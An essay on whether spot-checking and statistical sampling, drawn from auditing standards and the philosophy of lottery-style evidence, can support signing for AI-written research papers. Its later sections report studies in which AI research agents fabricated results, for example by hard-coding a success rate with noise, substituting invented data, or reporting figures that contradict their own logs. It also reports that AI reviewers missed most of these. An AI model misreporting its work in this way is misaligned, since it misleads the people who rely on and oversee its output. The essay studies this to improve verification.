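# Whether spot-checking and sampling assurance transfer to AI-generated research

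## How checking a sample can support a signature

Sampling assurance means vouching for a whole body of work after checking only part of it. A financial auditor may have looked at a few dozen invoices out of many thousands before signing an opinion on a company's accounts, and a factory inspector passes a shipment after opening some of the crates. The signer issues an attestation, a statement of what she vouches for and on what basis. Her signature can be honest and well founded even though she never saw most of the work, as long as the part she checked is a reliable guide to the rest.

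The same practice is becoming attractive in science. AI systems now do most of the analysis, proof or writing in some research, while people and organisations still put their names to the results. A spot check's ability to support such a signature depends on certain assumptions. Auditors have written these down in some detail, so their rules are a good place to start.

### The auditors' rules

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress established, oversees the audits of public companies in the United States. Its standard on sampling, *AS 2315*, has text that goes back to 1983. *AS 2315* defines sampling as testing fewer than all of the items in an account, or in a group of similar transactions, in order to judge some feature of the whole. An auditor who looks at three invoices to learn how a client's billing works is not sampling in this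 sense, because she draws no conclusion about the invoices she did not see. The whole set of items that a sample represents is the batch, which statisticians call the population.

The board accepts some uncertainty for economic reasons. The auditor weighs the cost and time of examining everything against the harm that could follow from a wrong conclusion. If these factors do not justify some uncertainty, "the only alternative is to examine all of the data", though the board adds that this is seldom the case. A signer who uses sampling for another kind of work has to make the comparison again for that work.

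Two sorts of uncertainty remain. Sampling risk is the risk that the sample differs from the batch by chance and leads the auditor to a different conclusion than she would have reached by applying the same test to every item. It shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk is the risk that the conclusion is wrong for any other reason, and a larger sample does not reduce it. An auditor may choose a test that cannot reveal the error. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts in a ledger will not reveal debts that were never recorded there. She may also examine a document that contains a misstatement and fail to recognise it. Both failures can also occur when checking research. For instance, checking the claims printed in a paper cannot reveal an experiment that the system ran and left out.

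According to paragraph .11 of the standard, planning, supervision and the proper conduct of a firm's audit practice can reduce nonsampling risk "to a negligible level". PCAOB (2024) adopted an amended version along with a wider quality-control standard, QC 1000. Both take effect on 15 December 2026, and the PCAOB reaffirmed QC 1000's date in September. The amendment changes "a firm's audit practice" to "a firm's audit" and removes a cross-reference to a standard that the board is withdrawing, but these edits are minor and the phrase "to a negligible level" remains.

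The appendix to the standard goes a step further and takes the negligible level for granted. It contains a planning formula:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is audit risk, the chance that a material misstatement survives the whole process. IR is the chance that one arises, CR the chance that the company's controls miss it, AP the chance that the auditor's analytical procedures and other tests miss it, and TD the chance that her detailed, sample-based test misses it. An auditor who wants an audit risk of 5 per cent, and who puts the other factors at 1, 0.5 and 0.3, can allow a TD of 0.05/(1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33 per cent. If she can't rely on controls or other tests, TD has to be 5 per cent. The formula has no term for the chance that the auditor misreads an invoice. A footnote assumes that this nonsampling risk is negligible, "based on the level of quality controls in effect". The older PCAOB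 footnote, which applied to fiscal years beginning before 15 December 2010, has the same sentence, and the 2024 release doesn't change the current footnote.

This relies heavily on quality controls. In the same release, the PCAOB wrote that about 40 per cent of the company audits its inspectors reviewed in 2022 had at least one deficiency in which the auditor lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for the opinion, up from about 34 per cent in 2021 and 29 per cent in 2020. These failures to do the required work make it hard to accept "negligible" without further evidence, although they do not show that the accounts were wrong or how often auditors overlook an error in front of them.

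Auditors should also select items so that they can expect the sample to represent the batch, which means that every item should have a chance of being selected. The PCAOB accepts random selection and also "haphazard" selection, in which the auditor picks items without any conscious pattern. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the sampling experts of six large audit firms and found that five allowed haphazard selection when testing controls. Only one of the five asked for a larger sample in return, although some evidence suggests that auditors struggle to pick without bias. The arithmetic of sampling doesn't hold for haphazard selection, because it requires a random sample, in which items are drawn by chance and each has a known probability of selection. In a judgement sample, a reviewer picks the items where she expects errors.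 She may well find more of them this way, but she can't use the sample to estimate the error rate among the items she didn't check.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose that a share *p* of the items in a batch contain an error, and that a checker draws *n* items at random and recognises every error she meets. A single draw misses the errors with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* draws miss them, leaving her with a clean sample, with probability

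(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 5 per cent, 58 draws will all be clean 5.1 per cent of the time, and 59 draws 4.8 per cent of the time. So 59 is the smallest sample for which a clean result would have less than a one-in-twenty chance if the true error rate were 5 per cent or higher. Auditors therefore say that 59 clean checks support "below 5 per cent" at 95 per cent confidence. 59 is also the largest of the sample sizes that Christensen and colleagues worked out from the firms' answers about testing controls. The smallest was 22 (below 10 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence), and all of them were planned on the expectation of finding nothing wrong.

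When *n* checks find no errors, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate *p* is roughly 3/*n*, provided *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It follows from setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. The right side is very nearly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*. Sixty clean checks put the bound at about 5 per cent, and three hundred put it at about 1 per cent.

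The size of the batch barely affects the result. The formula assumes that the checker puts each item back before drawing the next. For 60 draws from a batch of 2,000 with 100 bad items, the exact chance of a clean sample without putting items back is 4.4 per cent, against 4.6 per cent from the formula. Sixty checks therefore provide about as much evidence about a batch of 200,000 items as about one of 2,000, which is a large part of the method's appeal when output grows faster than the number of people able to read it.

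The PCAOB gives almost the same example, in which the tolerable rate, the highest error rate the auditor would accept, is 5 per cent. If she finds no errors in 60 items, she may conclude that the sampling risk is acceptably low. If she finds two or more, she may conclude that the risk is too high. The binomial formula supports the second conclusion. At a true error rate of 5 per cent, a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer errors about 42 per cent of the time, so finding two does little to rule out a bad batch.

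The deviations that auditors count in this case are lapses in a control, such as a payment with no record of approval. Many such payments are genuine, so the rate of wrong entries in the books is normally lower than the rate of deviations. This margin does not carry over to research, where a false claim is itself the error, so the signer's 5 per cent is a rate of actual errors.

### A hundred papers, sixty checks

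AI systems already write papers in batches. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a Fully Automated Research System that chose its projects, ran experiments and wrote up the results with no human intervention during execution. It produced 166 complete papers on 67 topics in AI. The system started on 12 February 2026 and ran for more than 417 hours, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), a study of tools for overseeing such systems. That is about one paper every two and a half hours.

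Reviewing the papers took longer than writing them. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews over about three weeks in March and April, covering 140 of the papers and leaving 26 unreviewed. Tang and colleagues report that the reviewers found occasional strong work, along with narrow experiments, weak methods and integrity problems. Such a review gives ratings and an integrity check for a paper as a whole, which is much less than checking every claim in it.

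Other systems produce different outputs and build in different amounts of checking. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) presents The AI Scientist. One of that system's manuscripts scored above the average acceptance threshold for human papers at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) includes a computational-physics pipeline that ran for six days with no scientific input from people, searched about 11,000 papers and drafted a manuscript with three candidate findings. The pipeline's internal gates establish that the numbers are consistent with one another, but not that the findings are true.

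Nobody has enough readers to check all this. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the year before, and that its programme committee tripled to 28,000 people. Most reviewers are unpaid, and many are graduate students or postdocs. The largest preprint server, arXiv, has begun to cap the number of papers an individual may submit. Jones (2026) discusses the cap in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* in the context of a surge of low-quality output that AI has helped to produce.

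Checking claims one by one is even slower than reviewing. For *Beyond fabrication* (2026), researchers checked 256 numerical claims by hand from 18 papers by AI agents, about 14 per paper, to see whether each number had a source in the agent's files and came from the right experiment, metric and run. They also built an automatic checker, but it could verify only some of the claims in the papers. Of the 85 claims it certified, 78 proved traceable.

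Some signers can avoid having to choose what to read. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company takes responsibility for the correctness of proofs that its system generated, and it helped to formalise them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. Most empirical research has no equivalent check, so the signer still has to choose what to read.

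Suppose an AI system writes 100 papers, each with 20 claims that a competent reader could check. The signer draws 60 of the 2,000 claims at random, traces each one to the data, code or cited source, and finds no errors. She uses the claim as the sampling unit, rather than checking every claim in three papers, because the 20 claims in one paper may be right or wrong together and would then count for much less than 20 separate checks. Finding no errors in 60 checks puts the upper limit on the error rate at 4.9 per cent, just below her tolerable rate of 5 per cent. She signs an attestation that fewer than 5 per cent of the claims in these papers are false, at 95 per cent confidence, on the basis of 60 random checks.

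### The argument for signing

Her case for signing rests on four premises.

1. The system makes errors at a stable rate, so that what she learns from the claims she checked holds for all the work she signs for.
2. A sample of a size she can afford estimates that rate finely enough to compare it with the tolerable rate.
3. The errors follow patterns that reviewers know, so that she can choose checks that would expose them and can judge what a missed error would cost.
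4. She would recognise an error on meeting it.

If all four conditions hold, the clean sample justifies the signature. The formula covers only one of them, the precision of the estimate. It assumes that the signer recognizes errors, since any error the signer misses is counted as a clean item.

She doesn't need to assume the system is stable if her attestation covers only the 2,000 claims on the list. A random sample represents the list however it was produced, even if the system made more errors in February than in January. She does need that assumption if she uses the same 60 checks to vouch for the next hundred papers, or cites last month's clean record to justify a smaller sample this month. Auditors face a milder form of this problem when they test a company's controls, and the PCAOB says they should ideally use a method that can select items from the entire period under audit.

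The signer uses familiar patterns of error earlier, when deciding how to check a claim. An auditor often knows which accounts are more likely to contain misstatements. When she finds one, she asks whether it came from fraud, carelessness or a misunderstood instruction, because the cause helps her judge what else may be wrong. She can do this because people have been making bookkeeping mistakes for a very long time. AI systems that write whole papers date only from about 2024, and their developers keep replacing the underlying models.

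An auditor who doubts her sample can also rely on the other factors in the planning formula. One firm in the survey by Christensen and colleagues would accept 30 per cent confidence from a sample of transactions when risks were low and its analytical procedures were effective, but wanted 95 per cent when they were not. The signer of the hundred papers has no record of the system's internal controls and has run no other tests. All of her assurance has to come from her 60 checks, and if one of the premises they depend on is false, she has no other evidence.

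## What a sample says about the batch and about a single unchecked claim

The signer of the hundred papers has attested that fewer than 5 per cent of their 2,000 claims are false. Suppose an engineer is planning an experiment that depends on a number in one of the papers, and he asks her whether that number is right. It was not in the sample she checked. He wants an item attestation, a statement that this particular claim is right, but she signed a batch attestation, which only puts an upper limit on the share of claims that are false.

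Her sample gives her a probability for the single claim. If she began by treating every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then after *n* clean checks the chance that the next randomly drawn claim is right is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 60 clean checks that is 61/62, or 98.4 per cent. That probability applies to a claim drawn at random, but the engineer chose his because it was striking enough to build on. Striking results may well be wrong more often than routine ones, and she can't work out how much more often from 60 checks spread over claims of every sort. Even if the probability for his claim is 98 per cent, it is unclear whether that entitles her to tell him the number is correct.

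### The lottery problem

Philosophers have argued about a very similar case since Henry Kyburg described the lottery paradox in 1961. Someone holds one ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery. The ticket has a 99.9999 per cent chance of losing, which is higher than the probability of most things people believe, yet many philosophers deny that the holder knows it will lose. John Hawthorne made an influential case for this view in *Knowledge and Lotteries* (2004). *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*, by Hill and Schechter, sets out his arguments and then disputes them.

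One argument rests on parity between lottery tickets. If I can know from the odds that ticket 1 will lose, I can know the same about ticket 2, ticket 3 and so on. Combining things I know should give me something else I know, so I would know that all these tickets will lose, which is absurd. Hawthorne concludes that I don't know that ticket 1 will lose.

The signer is in the same position with her 1,940 unchecked claims, because her evidence for each is the same. If that evidence is enough for her to know that claim 1,412 is right, it is enough for her to know that the whole list is right. But on the assumption used above, the chance that all 1,940 are right is 61/2,001, about 3 per cent, and she should expect about 31 of them to be wrong. Unlike a lottery, which is sure to have a winner, a batch may contain no errors, but the argument still holds because it depends only on her being unable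 to know that the whole list is right.

Hawthorne also holds that people should use only what they know as a premise when deciding what to do. Suppose a lottery ticket holder reasons that his ticket will lose, so keeping it will bring him nothing, so he should sell it for a penny. Hawthorne thinks this reasoning is bad because the holder doesn't know that his ticket will lose. A signer could make the same mistake by reasoning that claim 1,412 is right, so rechecking it would teach us nothing, so we should save the money. She could then refuse every request to check an individual claim on the same grounds.

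Hawthorne doesn't commit to one theory of knowledge. According to a review of *Knowledge and Lotteries* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he leans towards the view that whether a person knows something depends partly on what is at stake for her and on which possibilities of error she has in mind. The reviewer objects that two travellers with the same itinerary would then differ in whether they know where the plane stops, merely because one has more to lose. The view would also be awkward for attestations, because a student writing a summary might know a claim is true from the same signature that leaves an engineer with a budget at risk not knowing it.

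### What checking the claim would add

If 98 per cent isn't enough, some other kind of evidence is needed. Nelkin, in *The lottery paradox, knowledge and rationality* (2000), argues that the holder of a lottery ticket doesn't know that it will lose and that it isn't even rational for him to believe it will. She defends this position again in a chapter of *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, a collection edited by Douven, where she argues that a high statistical probability alone never makes it rational to believe something outright.

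Nelkin's reason is based on what I would have to give up if the belief proved false. If I read that parliament has postponed a vote and then learn that the vote went ahead, I have to give up something I relied on, such as the newspaper's accuracy. If I believe my lottery ticket will lose and it wins, I have nothing to give up, because the odds were what I thought they were. The signer is in the same position if claim 1,412 proves false, because her attestation allows for 99 false claims and this may be one of them. If she had traced the number to its data and found that it matched, she would have to explain what went wrong.

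*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) discusses an earlier, legal version of the problem. Thomson imagines that Tice and Simonson, acting independently, both fire at a man they hate. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson five, and a single pellet kills the man. The probability that it came from Tice's gun is 95 per cent, but most people would be uncomfortable convicting Tice of murder on that basis. Thomson thinks this is because the evidence is not individualised, meaning that it lacks a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. A witness's report that the cab in an accident looked red is individualised evidence, because the cab's being red would explain why it looked red to him. The proportion of red cabs in town has no such connection to the accident.

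This requirement does not exclude statistics. Thomson allows that a gap between the racial make-up of a workforce and that of the local population can be individualised evidence, since an intention to discriminate would explain both the gap and the rejection of a particular applicant. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, argue that probabilities computed by software are not always bare statistics. A signer could therefore infer more from her sample if she also knew how the system produced its claims, for example that a script copied every number from a results file. She could not learn this from sixty clean checks alone.

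Smith, in *What Else Justification Could Be* (2010), explains the difference through normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if it would be abnormal for the claim to be false despite the evidence, meaning that this would need a special explanation. Suppose a computer picks its background colour at random, with a one in a million chance of red and otherwise blue. Bruce looks at the screen and sees blue. The computer's owner, in the next room, knows only the odds. Bruce runs the greater risk of error, since he might be hallucinating or the lighting might be odd, but any error of his would need an explanation, whereas the owner could be wrong just because red happened to come up. Smith concludes that Bruce has justification for believing the screen is blue and that the owner does not.

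On this account, then, the special value of a check does not come from a higher probability. In Smith's *Between Probability and Certainty* (2016), 100 people attend a concert for which only one ticket was sold, so each person there is 99 per cent likely to be a gatecrasher. An eyewitness who saw one of them climb the fence is probably less reliable than that, but courts will act on her testimony and not on the percentage. In *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality* (2020), Littlejohn and Dutant credit the idea of normic support with explaining why beliefs about lotteries differ from those based on sight or testimony, though they go on to challenge the idea.

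### The reply that a high probability is enough

Not everyone accepts that the ticket holder lacks knowledge. Hill and Schechter reject the parity argument because the risk of error accumulates when claims are combined. Two claims that are each 90 per cent likely may be only 80 per cent likely to be true together. A person can therefore know each of many things without knowing all of them. In the same way, the signer could know that claim 1,412 is right without knowing that the whole list is right.

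They also point out that people often do assert such things. If Dan wants to count on possible lottery winnings when working out whether he can afford a sailboat, his friend Jerry can reasonably tell him that they both know he won't win. In law, Krauss (2022) argues in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* that statistical evidence can be sufficient for a conviction or a finding of liability. The intuitions on the other side aren't universal either. Douven notes that experiments have often found that the public doesn't share the intuitions philosophers consider obvious, and that there is nowhere near a consensus on how to resolve the paradox.

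Hill and Schechter have to explain why it would be wrong to tell Mary that her ticket will lose while she is deciding whether to sell it for a penny. They answer that asserting something implies that it is the most relevant thing the speaker can offer. Mary's decision depends on her small chance of winning, so she needs to hear about that chance. The engineer likewise needs to know that there is perhaps a 2 per cent chance that the number is wrong, and a flat "it's right" would hide this from him.

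Thomson reaches similar advice from the opposite side. In her example, Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery, so he has a 95 per cent chance of losing. Alfred tells him, "I know you are going to lose", and suggests that he throw the tickets away. Alfred has invited Bert to rely on his word without having a guarantee that it is true, and Bert could complain even if he lost. The more a listener would lose by relying on a falsehood than by ignoring a truth, the surer the speaker must be of having a guarantee. Alfred could have said that Bert would very probably lose. DeRose's *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries* (1996) makes the same distinction between "It's probably a loser", which is fine to say, and "It's a loser", which is not.

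The signer has never met her readers, and some of them will make decisions that depend on the small chance of error. The safe course is therefore to state the error rate and say that she has not checked the individual claim. She can do this without settling whether a sample can give her knowledge of an unchecked claim.

The engineer can still act on a probability. Suppose his experiment costs $200,000 and will be worthless if the number is wrong, and a reliable check costs $1,000. With one chance in 62 of an error, going ahead unchecked has an expected loss of about $3,200, so he should pay for the check. If the experiment cost $20,000, the expected loss would be about $320 and he could reasonably go ahead. He doesn't have to decide in either case whether he knows the number is right.

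### Errors that add up and errors that sink the whole

Auditors can usually accept a batch attestation because errors in accounts can be summed, and an overstated invoice doesn't change the other invoices. The PCAOB asks the auditor to set a tolerable misstatement for each account, which is the most the account can be wrong by without making the financial statements materially wrong when combined with misstatements elsewhere. The auditor then projects the misstatement found in the sample onto the whole account. If she examines 50 items out of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000, the projected total is $60,000. In another of the board's examples the tolerable misstatement is $50,000, which a projected $60,000 would exceed and a projected $10,000 would fall well below.

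In a proof, or any argument in which each step depends on the one before, adding up the errors and comparing the total with a limit doesn't show whether the conclusion holds, because one false step can leave it without support. If an argument has *n* necessary steps and each is right with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that they are all right is *r*^*n*.

| Necessary steps | Each 95% reliable | Each 99% reliable | Each 99.9% reliable |
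|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

If errors are independent, a proof with 100 steps, each 99 per cent reliable, is correct throughout only 37 per cent of the time. The chance can be as high as 99 per cent if errors tend to occur together in the same proofs, and can fall to zero if they tend to be spread across different proofs.

The signer attests that fewer than 5 per cent of the claims in her 100 papers are false. Each paper has 20 claims. If every claim were necessary to its paper's conclusion, and 5 per cent of claims were wrong independently, only 36 per cent of the papers would be sound. But her attestation would also be true if 99 of the 2,000 claims were false and 99 papers contained one each, which would leave only one sound paper. It would be equally true if all 99 were in five papers, which would leave 95 sound. A reader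 therefore learns very little from it about how many of the papers he can trust.

Checking every step does not remove the problem entirely. Smith imagines a host whose fifty guests have all said they will come. Each is 90 per cent likely to turn up, but the chance that all fifty will is about one in 200. Normic support does not weaken when claims are combined, so on Smith's account the host's evidence normically supports the belief that everyone is coming. Smith admits that this is uncomfortable, and considers a hybrid view on which justification also requires a high enough probability. The hybrid view suits a long proof better, because a signer vouching for the proof needs evidence about each step and also needs the steps to be reliable enough that the whole is likely to hold.

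For a 95 per cent chance that 100 independent steps all hold, each step can have at most about a 1 in 1,950 chance of being wrong. Supporting a rate that low would take around 5,800 checks on similar steps with no errors found, by the formula for a clean sample, which is far more work than reading the 100 steps.

### Claims too important to leave to a sample

The auditing rules already contain the right principle for this. Under paragraph .21 of AS 2315, the auditor should examine individually any items for which, in her judgement, "acceptance of some sampling risk is not justified". The PCAOB's example is an item that could be misstated by as much as the tolerable amount. The auditor samples only from the remaining items.

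The research equivalent is a load-bearing claim, meaning one that would overturn the paper's main conclusion if it were false. A single false one can use up the entire allowance for error. Suppose that each of the hundred papers has three load-bearing claims. The signer would check all 300 and draw her 60 from the remaining 1,700, making 360 checks in all, six times her original number. She could then give an item attestation for each load-bearing claim, which most readers probably assumed they were getting.

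Without this separation, a low overall error rate can hide a high error rate among the claims that the conclusions depend on. If all 1,700 lesser claims were right and 90 of the 300 load-bearing claims were wrong, the batch would have an error rate of 4.5 per cent. Her original attestation would be true even though 30 per cent of the load-bearing claims were false.

An auditor can often see which items are large because the ledger records an amount beside each one, but a paper doesn't show how much depends on each claim. If a person wrote the argument, the signer can ask what the result depends on, and a competent author can usually answer. An AI system will also list what the result depends on if she asks. But if the system misunderstood its own argument, the list is likely to contain the same misunderstanding, so she needs a way to test it.

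She can do this by asking, for each claim, whether the conclusion would still hold if that claim were false. She needs to understand the field and read the whole paper, but she doesn't have to trace every number to its source. A second reader or a different AI system could independently draw up a list, and any claim on either list could be fully checked. It makes sense to include a claim when in doubt, because an unnecessary entry adds only one check. If she wrongly leaves a claim that the conclusion depends on among the 1,700, it has only a 3.5 per cent chance of appearing in her sample of 60.

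She could sample the labels instead, but the lottery problem would apply to them too. If she drew 60 of the claims marked as minor and found that every one was minor, there could still be about 80 mislabelled claims among the 1,700, and any one of them could invalidate a paper.

Some claims that a paper's conclusions depend on are never stated in the text. A machine-learning result, for example, may depend on an unstated assumption that the test data was absent from the training data. Auditors face the same problem with unrecorded debts, and the PCAOB suggests looking where those debts would leave a trace, such as in payments made after the period has ended. For an AI-written paper, the places to look are the code, the data files and the logs of what the system ran. Formal proofs are easier to check for missing assumptions because a checker such as Lean rejects any step that relies on an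 unstated premise, but the signer still has to confirm that the formal statement has the meaning the paper gives it.

### When errors do no harm

Research is less fragile than all this may make it sound. Many of a paper's claims are background, and a wrong date in the introduction doesn't affect the conclusions. Mathematicians often repair a faulty step in a proof without losing the theorem. Empirical conclusions often rest on several lines of evidence, any one of which would be enough.

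Redundancy of this kind can make a conclusion much more reliable. If an argument needs thirty steps and each is 99 per cent reliable, all thirty hold 74 per cent of the time. If the same steps instead form three separate arguments of ten, any one of which would establish the conclusion, at least one argument holds 99.9 per cent of the time, provided that the arguments fail independently. The conclusion then does not depend on any single step, and a signer could reasonably rely on sampling for most of the steps.

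But she has to confirm the redundancy before she relies on it. Three analyses in an AI-written paper may look like separate support but use the same data file or call the same function. If so, all three depend on that file or function, and it belongs among the items she checks in full.

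## Whether the error rate of AI research stays the same

Suppose the system that wrote the signer's hundred papers now writes another hundred, and her employer asks her to sign for those too. She could reasonably rely on the 60 checks she has already done only if the system still makes errors at about the same rate.

### Describing a finished batch and predicting the next one

Her first attestation did not depend on a stable error rate, because it covered only a finished batch. Suppose the developers replaced the underlying model halfway through the first hundred papers, and the share of wrong claims rose from 1 per cent in the first fifty to 8 per cent in the second. The error rate for the whole batch is 4.5 per cent, and her sample is a fair guide to it. But 4.5 per cent would be a poor forecast for the next hundred papers, because the new model will write all of them.

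To apply her earlier result to the new claims, the signer needs the old and new claims to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of any pattern of right and wrong claims. In practice, knowing a claim's date or version number must not help her guess where the errors are. Her 60 old checks would then be as good as a random sample from all 4,000 claims.

Manufacturers use a related idea called statistical control. A process is in control when its results vary only through the chance variation built into it, so past results show the range in which future ones should fall. A machine that spoils one part in ten, month after month, is in control even though errors are common, and a buyer can plan around that rate. The process is out of control if the machine spoils almost nothing until a new operator arrives and then spoils half its output.

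Even if the error rate stays the same, the signer can't forecast future results very precisely from 60 clean checks. If she again starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, the chance that her next 60 checks will also be clean is 61/121, or about 50 per cent. Finding an error or two next month would therefore not be a sign that the error rate had changed.

A real change in the error rate is also hard to detect with small samples. Suppose the true rate has been 3 per cent, and the signer investigates whenever a monthly sample of 60 contains six or more errors. Chance alone would trigger an investigation in fewer than one month in a hundred. But if the rate doubled to 6 per cent, she would still find five or fewer errors, and so not investigate, in about 85 per cent of months. She can't establish from her samples alone that the system is stable, so she also needs to know what could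 change its error rate and whether any of those things has happened.

### How far error rates differ between systems

AI research systems differ greatly, judging by *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It covers 144 AI-written papers with accompanying code, of which 90 came from three automated systems and 54 were submitted to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author.

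Their method, FabScore, has four stages. A coding agent, which is an AI model that can read files and run programs, first lists the figures and the numerical results in a paper's tables and results section, treating each as a claim. It then compares the claims with the code and any stored logs, which settles some of them, and runs the code to check the rest. Finally, it gives each claim one of six verdicts. One is "verified", two are for claims it could not verify because the relevant code was missing or the evidence was insufficient, and three are for fabrication of the data, the experiment or the reported result.

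"Fabrication" here means a mismatch between the paper and what the code does or produces, whether or not anyone meant to deceive, so an ordinary bug can count. A claim can pass and still be false, for instance if the code correctly runs a badly designed experiment. The fabrication rate is therefore related to the error rate the signer wants, but not identical to it.

Of the 6,978 claims, 50.0 per cent were verified, 28.8 per cent were unverifiable and 21.2 per cent were fabrications. The sources differed enormously.

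| Source | Papers | Claims | Fabrications | Unverifiable claims | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 1,271 | 13.9% | 3.6% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 530 | 50.9% | 7.4% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | 27 | 2,438 | 11.7% | 68.5% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | 27 | 1,387 | 53.6% | 16.5% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 1,352 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 10.0% |

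The overall figure of 21.2 per cent depends on how many claims each source contributed. If the five groups had equal weight, it would be 26.1 per cent. The overall figure is about fifty times too high for papers from FARS, the system that wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, and less than half the right figure for MLR-Agent's papers. The accepted conference papers also look better than they should, because the agent could not verify most of their claims. Of the claims it could settle, about 37 per cent were fabrications.

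Newer systems did not always do better. AI Scientist, from 2024, had a much lower rate than MLR-Agent, from the following year. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because AI Scientist worked from fixed datasets and a code template, while MLR-Agent had to write its own code for open-ended research. They attribute FARS's low rate to more advanced models and a more elaborate system of cooperating agents. These explanations are plausible, but the systems differ in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show which differences affected the rates.

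The kinds of fabrication give some idea of what might raise or lower the rate. Of the 1,479 cases, 1,174 were experiments that the code did not carry out as the paper described. In 45 per cent of these, a simulated or fixed value replaced part of the experiment. One conference paper reported a success rate of 85.5 per cent, but its script started from 0.85 and added random noise. Another 24 per cent had a wrongly implemented formula or metric. Another 206 cases were false results, most of which contradicted the system's own records. One FARS paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but its results file had 2.2. The remaining 99 cases concerned data, and in most of them the system had used invented data instead of the real data the paper described.

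Chen and colleagues think that systems take such shortcuts when an idea is too complex for them to implement. If so, the same system would make more errors on harder projects, and a signer who measured its error rate on easy projects would underestimate the rate on harder ones.

### What the measured rates leave out

Six AI researchers checked FabScore's verdicts on 30 of the papers. They confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that the coding agent had flagged, a precision of 98.6 per cent. Chen and colleagues did not measure recall, the share of real fabrications that a method flags, because finding every fabrication in a paper by hand would take too much work.

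There is some evidence that Claude Code, the agent in the main study, had low recall. When Chen and colleagues used a different agent, Codex, on the same 30 papers, it flagged 337 fabrications, and the researchers confirmed 270 of them. Codex raised more false alarms than Claude Code but also found many more real fabrications. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in roughly the same way, Claude Code found at most 53 per cent of the real fabrications, and the true overall rate could be well above 21.2 per cent.

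AI reviewers did far worse, raising concerns about only 13.8 per cent of the fabrications that FabScore found in the conference papers. A signer who took a steady record of clean AI reviews as evidence of a low and stable error rate could be badly wrong.

The measured error rate also depends on what is counted as an error. FabScore found fabrications in 3 of its 30 FARS papers, or 10 per cent. The volunteer reviewers recruited by Tang and colleagues flagged integrity problems in 39 of 140 papers from the same system, or 27.9 per cent. They looked for more kinds of problem, including invented citations, false claims of novelty and badly designed experiments. A signer who switched from the first method to the second could see the rate nearly triple even if the system had not changed.

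### How the mix of claims changes the rate

A system can also have several error rates at once. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that takes a dataset and a research objective, spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and searching the literature, and then writes reports on its findings. To measure its accuracy, they took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. Expert scientists marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different answer. The scientists did not see the code or papers the system had cited.

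The experts supported 79.4 per cent of the statements. Mitchener and colleagues give percentages for each type of statement instead of counts, but the counts below fit those percentages and add up to the right totals. The last column gives 95 per cent Wilson confidence intervals.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
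| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The intervals treat the statements as independent random draws. Since they all came from three chosen reports, the real uncertainty is greater.

Synthesis statements, which interpret the results and connect them with the literature, were the least accurate. Mitchener and colleagues think this is probably because Kosmos tends to treat a statistically significant result as a scientifically valuable one. These statements made up only 19 per cent of the sample. Suppose that they made up half of the next set of reports, while the other two types kept their present proportions. Those two types together had 70 of 83 statements supported, or 84.3 per cent, so the new overall accuracy would be

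0.5 × 84.3% + 0.5 × 57.9% = 71.1%

Accuracy would fall by eight percentage points even though Kosmos had not changed. A user might cause this just by asking Kosmos to interpret the results instead of describing the data.

The signer can allow for a different mix by estimating the accuracy of each type of statement separately and weighting the estimates to match the new batch. But this takes a lot of data. The interval for synthesis statements runs from 36 to 77 per cent, so in the example the new overall accuracy could be from about 60 to 81 per cent, even if she knew the other rates exactly.

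### Changes that make an old estimate unusable

Researchers can study some of these changes in a controlled way. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a short summary of each of 51 published papers, along with its figures, tables, references and, where available, code, and had them write the paper from these materials. The researchers then counted the claims in each new version that seriously contradicted the original.

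A newer model sometimes reduced errors substantially. With the Codex agent, moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 reduced the average number of serious errors per paper from 10.2 to 3.0. With Claude Code, moving from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 reduced it only from 12.0 to 10.4. A signer who heard that her system had a newer model could perhaps have guessed that errors had fallen, but not by how much.

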